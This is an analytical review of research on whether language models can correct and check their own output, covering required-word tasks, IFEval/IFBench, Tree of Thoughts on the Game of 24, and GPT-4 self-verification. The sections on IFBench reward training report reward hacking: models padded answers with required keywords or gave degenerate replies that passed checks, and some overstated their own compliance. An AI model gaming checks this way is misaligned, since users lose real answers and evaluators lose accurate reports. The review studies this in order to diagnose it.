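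Huang and colleagues noticed this and ran the experiment again with a June 2023 version of ChatGPT. They first used the original prompts, then replaced the first prompt with the list and one instruction: "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes *ALL* of the above concepts." The loop took seven model calls, one for the draft and two for each of three rounds.

| Prompts | Coverage after one call | Coverage after seven calls |
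|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| New first prompt, original revision prompts | 81.8 | 75.1 |

With the new prompt, a single call did better than seven calls had in either version of the original experiment, and revision then made the text worse. Even with the original prompts, the gain shrank from the published 23 points to 8.

The new prompt differed by more than the word "ALL". It asked for a paragraph instead of a sentence and left out the ten short examples. Huang and colleagues print one output from each prompt for the same list of 30 concepts. The original prompt produced a sentence of 38 words that uses 16 of the concepts, and the new one produced a paragraph of about 240 words that uses all of them except "rest". Some of the improvement surely comes from the extra room, and the experiment can't show how much. This matters if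 the task is strictly to write one sentence, but Madaan and colleagues describe it as writing "coherent and grammatically correct sentences", so a paragraph seems a fair answer.

The drop from 81.8% to 75.1%, or two words in a list of 30, is weaker evidence than it looks. Huang and colleagues applied Self-Refine's revision prompts, whose examples are single short sentences, to the new paragraphs. A model that follows those examples may shorten a paragraph and drop some of the required words. Huang and colleagues recommend putting equal effort into the first prompt and the revision prompts, but here the revision prompts got less.

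Even so, the rerun undermines the published gain as a measure of self-correction. Most of the omissions in the original drafts were not really mistakes, because nobody had told the model to include all the words. When it added them later, it was following an instruction it had just received.

The rerun doesn't show that missing words are hard to spot. With 47% of the words missing, the original loop still raised coverage by 8 points, a net recovery of about a sixth of the missing words. Neither team reports how often the model's feedback named the right words, although a program could have measured this by comparing each piece of feedback with the text. Kamoi and colleagues recommend that all self-correction research measure the quality of feedback directly, which would be easier here than on most tasks.

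Weak first prompts affected other tasks too. Madaan and colleagues reported their largest gain when GPT-4 wrote replies in a conversation, where judges' preference for its output rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. Kamoi and colleagues found that the first prompt for this task described the desired reply as "not interesting" and "not very engaging", while the feedback prompt rewarded replies for being interesting and engaging. In another task, reversing the sentiment of a review, some worked examples in the first prompt had the wrong target. Kamoi and colleagues add that studies of harmful text often have the same flaw, because researchers ask the model to avoid harmful content only when it revises.

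To avoid such false gains, Kamoi and colleagues require an experiment to start from the best possible initial response, written with all the instructions and information available for the revision. If revision still helps, the model has corrected something. The rule applies only to claims about a model's ability to correct itself. A user who cares only about the final text can start from a poor draft, but should then compare the loop with other ways of using seven calls, such as writing seven paragraphs and having a program pick the one with the most of the given words. Huang and colleagues compared the loop only with a single call.

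### What coverage misses

Coverage doesn't measure coherence, grammar or sense, so a bare copy of the list would score 100%. The sentence that Huang and colleagues print from the original prompt ends with a toddler pulling out a tool "to wrap their head around a headphone", which counts as covering tool, wrap and headphone. The paragraph from the new prompt reads better, but it describes friends playing basketball in the snow and one of them stopping to plaster a wall. Self-Refine's feedback prompt includes a question about whether the sentence makes sense, but the answer doesn't affect coverage.

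Later benchmarks applied the same kind of check to many other instructions, and models trained on those checks learned to exploit this weakness. IFEval (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) covers 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, such as including given keywords, avoiding commas or writing a certain number of paragraphs. By 2025, many models scored above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models too narrowly on those 25 kinds. They built IFBench, which has 58 new kinds, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on it.

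Pyatkin and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each instruction that passed the program's check. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench. But some outputs were absurd. One prompt asked what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit, and also required at least 972 words, five uses of "interview" and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model ignored the question and wrote the required words over and over in bold type.

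Newer and much stronger models do something similar, but less obviously. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had three AI judges rate how well leading models' IFBench answers addressed the underlying request. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro responded to the request alone with a full explanation, which the judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The program accepted this reply, but the judges rated it 2.00. Across the models tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers.

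Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because the judges ignored the constraint and a strange constraint can spoil any answer. A good tiramisu recipe, for example, has to repeat words. But Yoon and colleagues also found that much of the loss is avoidable. In five small-model set-ups, training on the program's checks alone raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered answer quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell even on prompts where the model had satisfied the constraint before training. The researchers then added a bonus for answers to which the original model assigned about the same probability, given the request alone, as it did to its own earlier answers. With the bonus, quality stayed at 4.59, but satisfaction rose only to 34.6%, less than half the earlier gain.

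When Yoon and colleagues tried a simpler bonus that rewarded answers just for being probable, a small model more than tripled the length of its answers by filling them with repeated phrases, and quality dropped from 3.98 to 1.91.

These results are about training, but a revision loop that stops at the first text to pass the program's check has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it accepts that text however bad it is otherwise.

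### Easy for a program, harder for a model

A program can count letters as easily as it can find a word, but for language models these tasks differ a lot in difficulty. *When Instructions Multiply*, a test of prompts with several instructions at once, also includes results for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on one instruction at a time. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gives these rates of success:

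| Instruction | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| Include given keywords | 98% |
| Avoid forbidden keywords | 95% |
| Write a set number of paragraphs | 87% |
| Keep to a total number of characters | 81% |
| Write a set number of sentences | 73% |
| Use a specific character a set number of times | 62% |

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports similar results. Seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the given keywords 88% to 99% of the time. They kept within a given range of reading ease, which a program calculates from the lengths of sentences and words, only 42% to 81% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on keywords, at 99%, but kept within the reading-ease range 54% of the time.

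These figures measure writing, but the same difficulty probably affects checking. A model can confirm that "violin" appears in a text by finding it once, but to confirm that the letter "e" appears 29 times, it has to count every one correctly. Models also process text as tokens, which usually contain several letters, rather than letter by letter. The required-word task is therefore about the most favourable case for a model's own check, and success on it is weak evidence that a model can check other instructions, even those that a program can check just as easily.

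Models also tend to judge their own compliance too favourably. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes models that stated the constraints on a program correctly in their plans, violated them in the code, and then overestimated how well they had complied. Self-correction depends on judging whether the output follows a rule, and a model can get this wrong even when it can state the rule correctly.

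### Revision when the first prompt is complete

IFEval allows a fairer test of self-correction than the original required-word task, because its prompts state every constraint from the start. Song, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it in *ProgCo* to compare several revision methods. In plain reflection, the model reviews and rewrites its answer. In ProgCo, their own method, the model first writes a checking program for the task without looking at its answer. It then works through the program line by line, as a computer would, and revises the answer if any check fails. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose final answer met every constraint after up to three rounds.

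| Model | First answer | Plain reflection | Self-Refine | ProgCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 59.7 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.0 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 87.8 |

Self-Refine improved all three models on IFEval, but by 1.5 to 2.6 points, compared with 9 to 30 points on required words. IFEval has about 540 prompts, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), so 2 points is about 11 prompts. On GSM8K, Self-Refine slightly lowered the scores of all three models. So even with a complete first prompt, Self-Refine helped with constraints but not with mathematics, although the difference was much smaller than the original experiment suggested. Stav and colleagues also report gains from intrinsic self-correction on tasks with explicit constraints.

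How a model checks its answer matters as much as whether it checks. On the same prompts, plain reflection lowered Llama's score by 8.5 points, while ProgCo raised it by 4. Writing a checking program first probably helps because it turns the vague question of whether the answer is good into a list of specific ones. Some of the program's lines describe checks that no ordinary program could run, such as whether a text has the structure of a letter, and the model has to judge those itself.

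Other checks are better left to a computer. When Song and colleagues let the models pass numerical operations to a real Python program, GPT-4o's score rose from 87.8% to 91.3% and GPT-3.5's from 62.0% to 64.1%. They attribute the improvement to more exact feedback on details such as word counts and keywords. The constraints and each model's ability to revise were the same in both versions, so doing the checks itself had lowered each model's score by at least that much. But with Python, the method is no longer intrinsic self-correction.

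Most real requests may not allow such a check. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a benchmark built from a company's own requests to its AI system. An automatic process looked for constraints in each request, wrote programs to check them, and discarded any that failed its tests. About a third of the sampled requests passed. Many of their constraints concerned structured data, such as which fields a record must contain. The benchmark's developers consider IFEval and IFBench unrepresentative of actual use.

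Some newer tests examine revision directly. In one part of IFBench, a model receives a finished answer and a request to rewrite it to meet a constraint. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained on ordinary requests met the constraint 71.7% of the time when rewriting, compared with 45.9% when the constraint came with the original task. A second model, which they trained from a version without instruction training, did slightly worse when rewriting (50.0%) than when the constraint came with the task (55.8%). *ReFormBench* (2026) is a larger test of format correction, with 5,000 variants of instructions that set three constraints each. It measures whether a model can correct several faults together as well as one at a time. Rewriting to a new constraint resembles the original Self-Refine experiment, because the model receives the requirement only after the draft exists.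 It tests whether a model can revise towards a stated goal, but not whether the model can notice that it has missed one.

Another way to use an easy check is to sample several answers and choose one that passes, but the result depends heavily on what does the checking. Self-consistency can't be used on free text because two answers are almost never identical. Song and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 compare several of its own IFEval answers and choose one. This did worse than a single answer, and they concluded that sampling doesn't suit this kind of task. But *VerIF* (2025), a study of training methods, reports that for two other models the chance of getting at least one fully compliant answer was over 20% higher with 64 attempts than with one, and a program that checks the constraints would always find such an answer if there was one.

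## Game of 24 solved by tree search

Choosing among finished answers works only if at least one of them is right. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead selects among partial answers, which raised GPT-4's success on fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles from 4% to 74%. Finished answers to this puzzle are easy to check, but the search relies mostly on a harder check, in which the model judges whether a partial answer can still succeed.

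### The rules and the full check

The Game of 24 allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with brackets anywhere. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), which is 6 × 4.

A full check must confirm that the expression uses each given number exactly once, contains only the four allowed operations, and equals 24. If the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, the expression 10 + 10 + 4 equals 24, but it uses 10 twice and leaves out 9 and 13. The expression 4! + 13 − 10 − √9 also equals 24 and uses each number once, but it needs a factorial (4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) and a square root. A checker that tests only the value would accept both.

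The checker has to calculate the value exactly because some solutions involve fractions along the way. For example, the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but a checker that rounds 8 ÷ 3 to 2.67 gets about 24.24 and rejects a correct answer. A program avoids this error by calculating with exact fractions.

### How the search works

Yao and colleagues treat the puzzle as a tree of partial solutions. The root is the four given numbers. Each branch applies one operation to two of the remaining numbers and replaces them with the result, so three operations leave a single number. An ordinary program runs the search and calls GPT-4 to propose steps and rate them.

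Potamitis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Fleet of Agents*, reprint the prompts for both jobs. To propose steps, GPT-4 sees the remaining numbers and a worked example that lists eight possible steps for 2, 8, 8 and 14, such as 8 ÷ 2 = 4, which leaves 4, 8 and 14. The example's list is incomplete (it omits 8 + 8), so the model may overlook useful steps too. To rate a step, GPT-4 sees only the numbers that would remain and judges whether they can reach 24, with the answer "sure", "likely" or "impossible". The program asks for three ratings of each candidate, keeps the best few candidates and repeats the process from there. In symbols,

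S′ₜ = { s followed by z : s in Sₜ₋₁, z in G(s) }

Sₜ = the b members of S′ₜ with the highest ratings

Here Sₜ is the set of partial solutions kept after step t, and G(s) is the set of next steps the model proposes from s. The breadth b, the number of partial solutions kept, was five in the main experiment.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the search with 4, 9, 10 and 13. One proposed first step is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. The model tries (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, then rates the state "impossible" on the grounds that the numbers are too big. The program drops this branch, which is correct because no combination of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24.

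Another first step is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13, and the program keeps it. From there the model proposes 13 − 6 = 7, which leaves 7 and 9, and 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6. No operation on 7 and 9 gives 24, but 4 × 6 does. Given a last prompt, the model then writes the three steps as one expression, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

### The results

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 puzzles from a website that ranks them by how long people take to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on those ranked 901 to 1,000. A dataset card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists a human success rate of 80% to 90% for puzzles of about this rank, with typical solving times of 10 to 15 seconds.

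The researchers compared tree search with direct answers and with chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write intermediate steps (here, three equations) before its answer. Some comparisons also used what they call ground-truth feedback, an accurate signal of whether each finished equation was correct, which a sound verifier can supply for this puzzle.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Ground-truth feedback |
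|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% | No |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% | No |
| Self-consistency over 100 chains of thought | 9.0% | No |
| Direct answer with up to 10 revisions | 27% | Yes, before each revision |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | Yes, to pick the answer |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% | Yes, to pick the answer |
| Tree, keeping 1 partial solution | 45% | No |
| Tree, keeping 5 partial solutions | 74% | No |

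The wider tree beat every alternative, including those with a perfect check of finished answers. With 100 puzzles, each score is uncertain by several points. According to the project's notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, a later rerun scored 69%, which the developers attribute to randomness in GPT-4's output.

About 60% of the chains of thought failed at their first operation, which either made the puzzle unsolvable or broke a rule. A model that writes from left to right and begins with "4 + 9" can no longer solve this puzzle, however good its later arithmetic is.

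Sampling more chains of thought helped less than the average score would suggest. If each had an independent 4% chance of solving any puzzle, 100 of them would include a right answer 98% of the time. The actual figure was 49%, so GPT-4 failed all 100 attempts on about half the puzzles and solved some of the others fairly often. Self-consistency could not help much either, because right answers were too rare to win the vote.

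### Judging finished and unfinished expressions

Checking a finished expression means doing three arithmetic operations and confirming that it uses the right numbers. Judging a partial solution is itself a search problem, because determining whether 6, 9 and 13 can be combined to make 24 is a smaller version of the same puzzle.

Two numbers can be combined to give at most six results: a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. A partial solution with three numbers left has at most 108 continuations, because there are three pairs to combine first, six results for each pair, and six ways to combine each result with the remaining number. Finding one continuation that reaches 24 proves that the partial solution is good. To prove that it is a dead end, a checker has to rule out every continuation, either individually or with an argument that covers them together. For the same reason,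 it is usually harder to prove that a logical formula is unsatisfiable than to prove that it is satisfiable.

The worked examples in the rating prompt show only a few combinations being tried before the numbers are rated by their size. Both 5, 6, 6 and 5, 7, 8 are rated "likely" after a couple of failed attempts, although 5 × 6 − 6 = 24 and none of the 108 continuations of 5, 7 and 8 reaches 24. GPT-4's ratings are therefore rough estimates. Yao and colleagues accept this, writing that ratings "only need to be approximately helpful for decision making".

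*FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of logic puzzles, tests how well models judge whether a partial solution can still succeed. For Game of 24, it uses a sample of 500 partial solutions, about half of them dead ends, with the correct answers determined by exhaustive search. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 56.4%, GPT-4o 82.6% and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, 97.4%.

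GPT-4o's errors were mostly rejections of partial solutions that could still reach 24. It recognised 95.6% of the dead ends, but its published precision implies that it also rejected about 30% of the viable partial solutions, compared with less than 1% for o1. Rejecting a viable partial solution hurts a search more than missing a dead end, because it may lose the answer rather than just waste some computation.

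Keeping several branches makes a wrong rejection less harmful, because most solutions can be reached by more than one route. If the model wrongly rejected 6, 9 and 13, the search could still start with 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10, and reach the same expression, or it could find a different solution, 4 × (9 + 10 − 13). With perfect proposals and ratings, one branch would be enough, so the rise from 45% to 74% with five branches shows how often GPT-4's first choice was wrong or incomplete.

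Partial solutions are also unusually easy to judge in the Game of 24, because they are never more than three steps from the end. On partly completed Sudoku grids, which can need dozens more digits, GPT-4o scored 52.4%, little better than guessing. It rated nearly every grid as solvable and recognised only 6.4% of the unsolvable ones.

### What the gain depends on

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026), a study of search methods for language models, gives a simple example of why judging partial solutions can be valuable. Suppose a solution takes n steps, each step has a one in two chance of being right, and no later step can repair a wrong one. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 1 ÷ 2ⁿ. If a checker can recognise a wrong step at once, the model can return to the last good point and try again, which takes two tries per step on average, or 2n in total.

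Suppose each step has a 50% chance of being right. With three steps, as in the Game of 24, checking only finished answers takes an average of eight complete attempts, or 24 steps, while checking each step takes six steps. With 20 steps, the averages are about 21 million steps and 40 steps. A perfect check of finished answers can therefore make up for an inability to judge individual steps on a short puzzle, but it quickly becomes impractical as puzzles get longer.

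During the first two steps of the tree search, the program uses ratings of partial solutions to choose which branches to keep. Checking finished answers matters only at the end, when the program picks from the remaining candidates. If none of the branches it kept can reach 24, the search has already failed by then. The tree's advantage over chains of thought therefore can't come mainly from the ease of checking a finished expression.

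But it may not come mainly from the ratings either. Yao and colleagues also ran the search with GPT-3.5 proposing steps, rating them, or both, and the choice of model mattered much more for proposing than for rating.

| Model proposing steps | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 19% |

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the rater lowered the success rate by 10 to 12 points, while replacing it as the proposer lowered the rate by 43 to 45. Yao and colleagues conclude that proposing steps is the bottleneck. If GPT-3.5's ratings were as close to guessing in the tree search as in the test by Chen and colleagues, the search still solved 64% of the puzzles with almost uninformative ratings. This inference is loose because the two experiments used different prompts and the tree search combined three ratings. A search with random ratings would settle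 the question, but Yao and colleagues don't report one for this puzzle.

They came closer to such a test with small crosswords, where the program abandons a branch if the model rates any remaining clue as impossible to fill. Without this rule, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%, so the ratings were useful, but they were sometimes wrong. For example, GPT-4 mistook the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda". Of the 20 crosswords, the search without the rule found complete solutions to three that the normal search had missed.

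Stechly and colleagues challenge the need for a tree search. For each of the same 100 puzzles, they sampled 150 direct answers from GPT-4 and used a sound verifier to pick out any correct ones. This solved 70% of the puzzles, about as many as the tree search, without judging partial solutions. They chose 150 because, by Yao and colleagues' figures, one tree search costs about as much as 150 chains of thought. But direct answers are shorter, so 150 of them cost about $0.20 at the same prices, compared with $0.74 for the tree search.

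That 70% is hard to reconcile with the 33% that Yao and colleagues report for the best of 100 direct answers. Fifty more samples can't plausibly explain the gap, so the prompts, the version of GPT-4 or the sampling settings probably differed. Tree search's lead over plain sampling with a verifier remains uncertain until someone runs both under the same conditions.

Stechly and colleagues attribute the tree's success to having a classical search algorithm do the planning, so that the model only has to supply single steps and rough ratings. They expect such methods to fail beyond the simplest toy problems. The Game of 24 is easy to search. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) analyses it with a technique from classical planning that discards any state without a new combination of facts, and reports that a search could discard 88.2% of states on average.

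### Selection rather than correction

Kamoi and colleagues classify Tree of Thoughts as generate-and-rank because it revises nothing, though it selects at every step instead of once at the end. When GPT-4 rates 10, 13 and 13 as impossible, the program drops the branch and continues from another one, without prompting GPT-4 to explain what went wrong or repair the step 4 + 9.

The boundary is less clear in other versions of the method. When the program reaches a dead end in a crossword, it goes back to an earlier point and tries something else, which a person might well call correcting a mistake. Yao and colleagues also describe self-refinement as a special case of their framework, a tree with limited depth and breadth. But in the Game of 24, the program never returns to a branch it has dropped, so Kamoi and colleagues' classification fits.

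The 74% success rate shows that a model can help a search program choose between partial solutions. It does not show that the model can repair a wrong expression or reliably confirm a finished one. GPT-4's accuracy at confirming finished expressions would have to be measured separately.

In the experiment's one test of revision, GPT-4 saw its earlier attempts and had up to ten chances to reflect on its mistakes and write a new answer. Success rose from 7.3% to 27%, but this was not intrinsic self-correction, because GPT-4 was told truthfully after every attempt whether it was correct. The result also does not show how much the reflection helped. Eleven fresh answers with the same feedback would solve somewhere between 7.3% and the 33% that 100 fresh answers solved, so revision may have beaten fresh sampling or only matched it.

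Revision without such a signal did better on a task with no formal check. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write four-paragraph passages in which each paragraph ended with a given sentence, and then revise them unless it judged them perfectly coherent. The average coherence score rose from 6.19 to 7.67 out of 10, slightly above the 7.56 for tree search without revision. But GPT-4 also gave the scores, so the revisions may only have brought the passages closer to what GPT-4 rates highly.

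### Accuracy and cost of later search methods

Later researchers have used GPT-4 on the same 100 puzzles to look for searches that need less computation. Potamitis and colleagues run several copies of the model in parallel and regularly move them from poorly rated partial solutions to better-rated ones. They also tested Algorithm of Thoughts, which puts examples of a whole search into one prompt so that the model searches in a single answer. Azarmehr and colleagues developed Caterpillar of Thoughts, which extends one partial solution at a time, favouring those the model rates closest to success.

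| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 direct answers and a sound verifier | 70% | about $0.20 | not reported |
| Algorithm of Thoughts | 49% | $0.21 | not reported |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 5 | 74% | $0.74 | 19,200 |
| Fleet of Agents | 76% | $0.63 | not reported |
| Caterpillar of Thoughts, up to 10 rounds | 78% | not reported | 14,200 |
| Caterpillar of Thoughts, up to 15 rounds | 81% | not reported | 15,300 |

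The token counts include both the prompts and the model's output. Yao and colleagues count 6,900 tokens for the tree, which would mean the caterpillar method uses about twice as many tokens as the tree instead of a fifth fewer. But that count doesn't match their price of $0.74. At GPT-4's rates of $30 per million prompt tokens and $60 per million output tokens, the 5,500 output tokens they report cost $0.33. The remaining $0.41 would pay for about 13,700 prompt tokens, but they list 1,400. With 13,700 prompt tokens, the total would be 19,200, so the count of 6,900 is probably a misprint and the comparison by Azarmehr and colleagues is fair on this point.

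The comparison is less fair in other ways. The caterpillar search ran twice on each puzzle and counted as successful if either run found a solution, while the tree search ran once. The caterpillar search also stopped as soon as it reached an expression that passed the full check, while the tree search must go through all three levels. Some of the saving therefore comes from stopping when a finished answer passes the easy check, which a tree search could also do in its last step. The 7-point lead on 100 puzzles is also not much larger than the 5-point difference between two runs of the original tree search.

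Azarmehr and colleagues, whose theory underlies the caterpillar method, define the value of a partial solution as the average number of further steps that the best possible search would need from there. They prove that if these values are known exactly, the best strategy is to extend the current partial solution, move to the new one if its value is lower, and otherwise discard it and try again. The resulting tree is a single path with short side branches, which looks like a caterpillar.

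A language model can only estimate these values. If its errors are random and independent, averaging repeated estimates keeps the search efficient. But Azarmehr and colleagues prove that if the errors can follow any pattern, every search method may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the best search, even when the estimates are within a small fixed percentage of the truth. Asking GPT-4 to rate the same numbers three times therefore helps with occasional slips, but not if it makes the same mistake each time. Such errors do limited harm in the Game of 24 because every solution is only three steps long.

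## GPT-4 checking its own puzzles, colourings and plans

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly and colleagues measured how well GPT-4 can confirm a finished answer, which the tree-search experiments didn't do. They used puzzles, graph colourings and plans that a short program can check perfectly, and ran the same revision loop with GPT-4 judging its own answers and with the program judging them. GPT-4's verdicts lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks and raised it on the other, while the program's raised it on all four.

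### The tasks and the loop

Each task had 100 problems. The Game of 24 puzzles were the ones Yao and colleagues had used for tree search. The colouring problems were small random graphs.

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which a hand rearranges blocks into stacks, moving one block at a time and lifting only blocks with nothing on top. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. A correct plan is to lift yellow off orange, put yellow on the table, pick up orange and stack it on red. Checking a plan means following the actions in order, confirming that each is allowed at that point, and comparing the final arrangement with the goal.

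The fourth task was Blocksworld with unrelated words in place of the usual names. For example, an action called "succumb" requires a condition called "pain". The renaming makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, but it prevents a model from relying on what its training text contains about blocks.

GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) answered the problem and was then prompted separately to check its answer. If it accepted the answer, the loop stopped. If not, its criticism went into the next prompt, along with all the earlier answers and criticisms. After 15 rounds, the loop stopped and returned the latest answer, whether or not it was correct.

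In the other version, a sound verifier supplied both the verdict and the criticism. For plans this was VAL, a widely used plan-checking program. The researchers also varied the verifier's feedback, which could be a bare statement that the answer was wrong, the first error, or every error. The ranges in the last column cover these variations.

| Task | Single answer | Loop checked by GPT-4 | Loop checked by a sound verifier |
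|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36–38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 34–38% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60–87% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 6–10% |

The Blocksworld result is an exception to the pessimistic reading of this experiment. Without outside help, GPT-4 solved 15 more problems out of 100 than it did with a single answer. Self-consistency over 15 answers reached only 42%, so voting would not have produced the same gain. A sound verifier still did better, and the size of the gain is uncertain because a score on 100 problems can easily be off by several points.

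### How often GPT-4 misjudged an answer

Stechly and colleagues also tested the checker separately, on answers that they knew to be right or wrong.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | Right answers rejected (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

GPT-4 rejected almost all colourings and disguised Blocksworld plans, whether or not they were correct, so it caught most of the wrong ones. Its overall accuracy on disguised plans was 79.6%, higher than on ordinary Blocksworld, because about four-fifths of the test plans were wrong.

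A checker like this ruins the loop by sending right answers back for revision. About 16 of GPT-4's first 100 colourings were right. If GPT-4 accepts 4.2% of right colourings when checking, it will probably accept at most one of those 16 and send the others back with criticism of errors that don't exist.

But false rejections alone don't explain a score of 2%. If each rejection led to a new attempt as good as the first, the last attempt would still be right about 16% of the time. The later answers must have been worse than the first ones, probably because of the criticisms.

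GPT-4's criticisms could be badly wrong, as one of the printed runs shows. The graph has 14 points and 17 lines, and GPT-4's second colouring has a single mistake, at the line between points 3 and 11. In its criticism, GPT-4 listed three clashes, between points 2 and 3, 7 and 11, and 9 and 13. No line joins any of those pairs, and it missed the real clash. GPT-4 invented a line in about half of the 500 colourings it judged, usually between two points that happened to have the same colour.

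GPT-4's criticisms of Blocksworld plans were also poor, although its verdicts were fairly good. Of GPT-4's own plans, 40 contained an impossible action. It rejected 25 of these, but never correctly identified the first impossible action and its unmet conditions. So the loop probably improved results on Blocksworld by giving GPT-4 another try after a rejection, with little help from the criticisms.

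### Why most accepted answers can be wrong

When right answers are rare, most of the Game of 24 answers that GPT-4 accepts can be wrong, even though its error rates as a checker look tolerable. Suppose it writes 1,000 answers and 5% of them are right. The checker accepts 79.3% of the 50 right answers, which is about 40, and 10.4% of the 950 wrong ones, which is about 99. Only 40 of the 139 accepted answers, or 29%, are right.

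In general, let p be the share of answers that are right, a the false positive rate and b the false negative rate, as in the earlier formula for the gain from one round. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = p(1 − b) ÷ [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

By this calculation, 75% of the Blocksworld plans that GPT-4 approves would be right, compared with 40% of its single answers. For colouring the figure is 11%, which is below the 16% of single answers that are right. GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of right colourings and 6.5% of wrong ones, so its approval was not evidence that a colouring was right.

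In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the difference between this share and the original accuracy the "verifier gain". It estimates how much accuracy would rise if a model kept producing new answers until the checker accepted one. In tests with 144 solver-checker pairings, it predicted the actual gain better as the number of allowed attempts rose from three to ten.

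By this measure, GPT-4's checking should have raised scores by 24 points on the Game of 24 and 35 on Blocksworld, and lowered them by 5 on colouring. With the loop, scores actually fell by 2 points on the Game of 24, rose by 15 on Blocksworld and fell by 14 on colouring. The tasks rank in the predicted order, but the results are 9 to 26 points worse than predicted.

The limit of 15 rounds explains little of the difference. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for a fixed number of attempts n:

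chance of ending with a right answer = (share of accepted answers that are right) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Here s is the chance that the checker accepts any one answer, about 14% for the Game of 24. With 15 attempts the formula gives 26%, but GPT-4 scored 3%.

A better explanation is that the error rates came from a much wider set of expressions than GPT-4's own attempts. The set had 4,100 expressions from 1,000 puzzles of all difficulties. GPT-4 wrote only 100 of them. The researchers constructed the other 4,000, which were correct solutions, solutions with one operation or one number changed, and random expressions.

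Many of the constructed errors were easy to reject. GPT-4 judged 95.5% of the random expressions correctly, though it calculated the value of only 48.8% correctly. A miscalculated value still led to the right verdict as long as it wasn't 24. GPT-4 judged only 71% of its own 100 answers correctly.

Assume that about five of those 100 answers were right, in line with its usual score. At least 24 of the 29 wrong verdicts must then have been acceptances of wrong answers, a false positive rate of 25% or more. At most 15% of the answers that it accepted would have been right, about half the share in the calculation above. GPT-4 showed the same weakness on its own Blocksworld plans, accepting 17 of the 45 wrong ones, or 38%, compared with 18.6% in the whole test. (It rejected only two of the 55 right ones.)

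The criticisms made results worse here too. For the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11, GPT-4 rejected an answer and proposed (11 − 2) × 5 + 8, which equals 53, as the correct one.

### Checking step by step

The Game of 24 check was also a poor test of what GPT-4 could do. The prompt used to measure the error rates allowed only a verdict and a value, with no working. GPT-4 also had to judge whether the expression used "only the given numbers", but the prompt as printed doesn't list those numbers.

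In an appendix, Stechly and colleagues report testing a prompt that listed the numbers and asked GPT-4 to think step by step. False positives fell to 0.2% and false negatives to 4.3%. At these rates, if 5% of answers are right, about 96% of accepted answers are right. The loop's score rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% it reached with a sound verifier.

GPT-4's improvement from 5% to 32% deserves more attention than it gets, because it used no outside information and the same loop had failed on this task under a worse prompt. Stechly and colleagues emphasise that a gap of six points remained and that the checks needed 17 times as many output tokens. Both points are fair, but the gap is small for a test of 100 puzzles. On this task, the model could perform the easy check almost perfectly once it could use more tokens.

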